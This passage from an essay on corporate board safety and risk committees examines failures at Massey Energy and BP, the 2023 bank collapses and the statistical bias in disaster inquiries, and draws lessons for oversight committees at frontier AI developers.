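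Massey took some steps afterward, including a program to find and remove hazards, but the number of safety citations against its mines rose every year from 2005 to 2009. In 2009 inspectors issued 10,653 citations and orders, or about 29 a day. Part of the increase may have come from stricter inspections across the industry after Congress passed a new mine safety law in 2006. But stricter inspections can't explain why Massey, only the sixth-largest US coal producer, had more violations over the decade than any other mining company.

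On April 5, 2010, an explosion at Massey's Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. A report commissioned by the state's governor blamed poor ventilation, badly maintained water sprays, and too little of the crushed limestone that stops coal dust from igniting. Inspectors had cited the mine over its ventilation every month in 2009. That year they ordered miners out of parts of the mine 48 times for serious and repeated violations, a rate nearly 19 times the national average.

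Strine found that the board had directed none of its efforts at the chief executive, Don Blankenship, or other top managers. Blankenship controlled large and small decisions about safety at individual mines. In a 2005 memo he told mine superintendents that if they received orders to do other work, they should "ignore them and run coal", though he wrote days later that he had not meant to put profits ahead of safety. He also insisted that the federal regulator was picking on Massey because its mines were not unionized. The lead independent director agreed, so that director had a reason to discount the regulator's citations.

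Massey is the clearest case of a board that lacked the will to act. Even if the reports had been much better, the directors might still have read them as proof of the regulator's bias. A safety committee at a frontier developer could similarly hear that outside evaluators want to slow the company down or don't understand the technology. This will sometimes be true, so the committee needs someone without a stake in the product to check each complaint on its merits.

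### BP

The numbers BP's directors relied on were improving when an explosion at the company's Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured about 180 on March 23, 2005. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Recommendations Status Change Summary* says that BP had an ethics and environment assurance committee that monitored safety, but that none of the company's directors had a background in refinery operations or process safety.

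Process safety means preventing leaks, fires and explosions, while personal safety means preventing accidents such as falls, which usually hurt one worker at a time. A refinery can reduce falls by repairing its stairs even as the alarms on its tanks stop working. BP had emphasized personal safety, and the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), chaired by former US secretary of state James Baker, found that BP mistook its declining injury rates for evidence that its refineries were under control.

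BP had better data at lower levels of the company. According to the Department of Energy's (2007) summary of the panel's findings, BP combined figures from different refineries as they moved up the company, so details about each refinery were lost. Executives either never received the details or didn't respond to them effectively. Some warnings were obvious, however. The Texas City refinery had three major accidents in 2004, and BP's executives still told it to cut its 2005 spending by 25%.

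Expertise would probably have helped here more than in the other three cases. A director who had run a refinery would have known that injury rates are a poor guide to the risk of explosions and could have asked for a count of overdue equipment inspections. The Chemical Safety Board recommended adding one such director to the committee. BP instead appointed several directors with relevant backgrounds and hired an independent expert to advise the committee on the company's refineries. The agency accepted this in 2016.

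In April 2010, well after BP began reforming its refineries, an explosion killed 11 people on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico. The expert's work for the committee covered refining but not offshore drilling. Directors who have learned from one disaster may focus on the part of the company where it happened and miss a similar danger elsewhere.

A frontier developer could repeat BP's mistake by relying on measures of everyday problems. Suppose its safety committee tracks how often a chatbot gives users false or offensive answers, and the rate halves in a year. That is an improvement, but it is almost no evidence of whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. The committee would need separate measures of that rare danger, such as how often expert testers get past the model's safeguards.

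### What the four failures share

All four companies had a committee for the risk, and all four boards had the legal power to replace the chief executive. A stronger committee charter would therefore not have been enough. The directors struggled to act against successful executives before a disaster forced them to. Tolstedt's division had a strong financial record, and Massey's market value had grown more than fourfold under Blankenship.

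At the two banks and BP, directors also depended on information that had passed through the managers whose work it described. This could cause trouble even if the managers didn't lie, as at BP, where they only averaged the figures. The obvious remedy is to let the committee hear directly from the people who collect the data, without the chief executive present, and to give the committee a say over those people's pay and dismissal. Any kind of committee could do this for AI.

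That remedy might not be sufficient. Massey's directors already had independent information, in the form of thousands of government citations, but no agreed point at which they would have to act. The consumer lender's rule sets such a point by requiring a return to the old model if a monthly sample contains 25 errors. This is useful because the directors commit themselves before anyone has a reputation to defend. Silicon Valley Bank had limits, but breaching them had few consequences.

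### Why failed committees can mislead

Officials write long reports about mines that explode, but not about mines where a safety committee noticed bad ventilation and had it repaired. A collection of disaster reports therefore can't show how often committees fail.

Suppose 1,000 companies run dangerous plants, and 900 of them have a safety committee. Over ten years, a company without a committee has a 4% chance of a disaster, and a committee halves that to 2%. There would be about 18 disasters at companies with a committee and four at companies without one. Someone who read the inquiries into all 22 disasters would find a safety committee in 82% of them and might wrongly conclude that such committees are useless.

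Today's General Counsel's *Is Deference to Risk Committees Hazardous?* (2023) reports the lawyer Richard Cassin's alarm that Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic Bank all had separate risk committees and all collapsed in 2023. He suspected that the other directors had deferred to those committees. He may be right, and Stulz and colleagues also list disengagement by other directors among a committee's drawbacks. But if 90% of large banks have a risk committee, there is a 73% chance that any three picked at random will all have one, so this pattern would be likely even if the committees had no effect on bank failure. The collapses show only that a risk committee can't guarantee a bank's survival.

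Ten years without a disaster is equally weak evidence that a committee prevents them, because in the example 96% of the companies without a committee would also go ten years without one.

Inquiries also make warnings look clearer than they were. Wells Fargo's directors saw sales practices listed as one of 19 risks, and a committee that treated all 19 as emergencies would have had little time for any of them. A fair test of a committee would have to include how many of the other 18 risks the directors correctly decided to leave alone.
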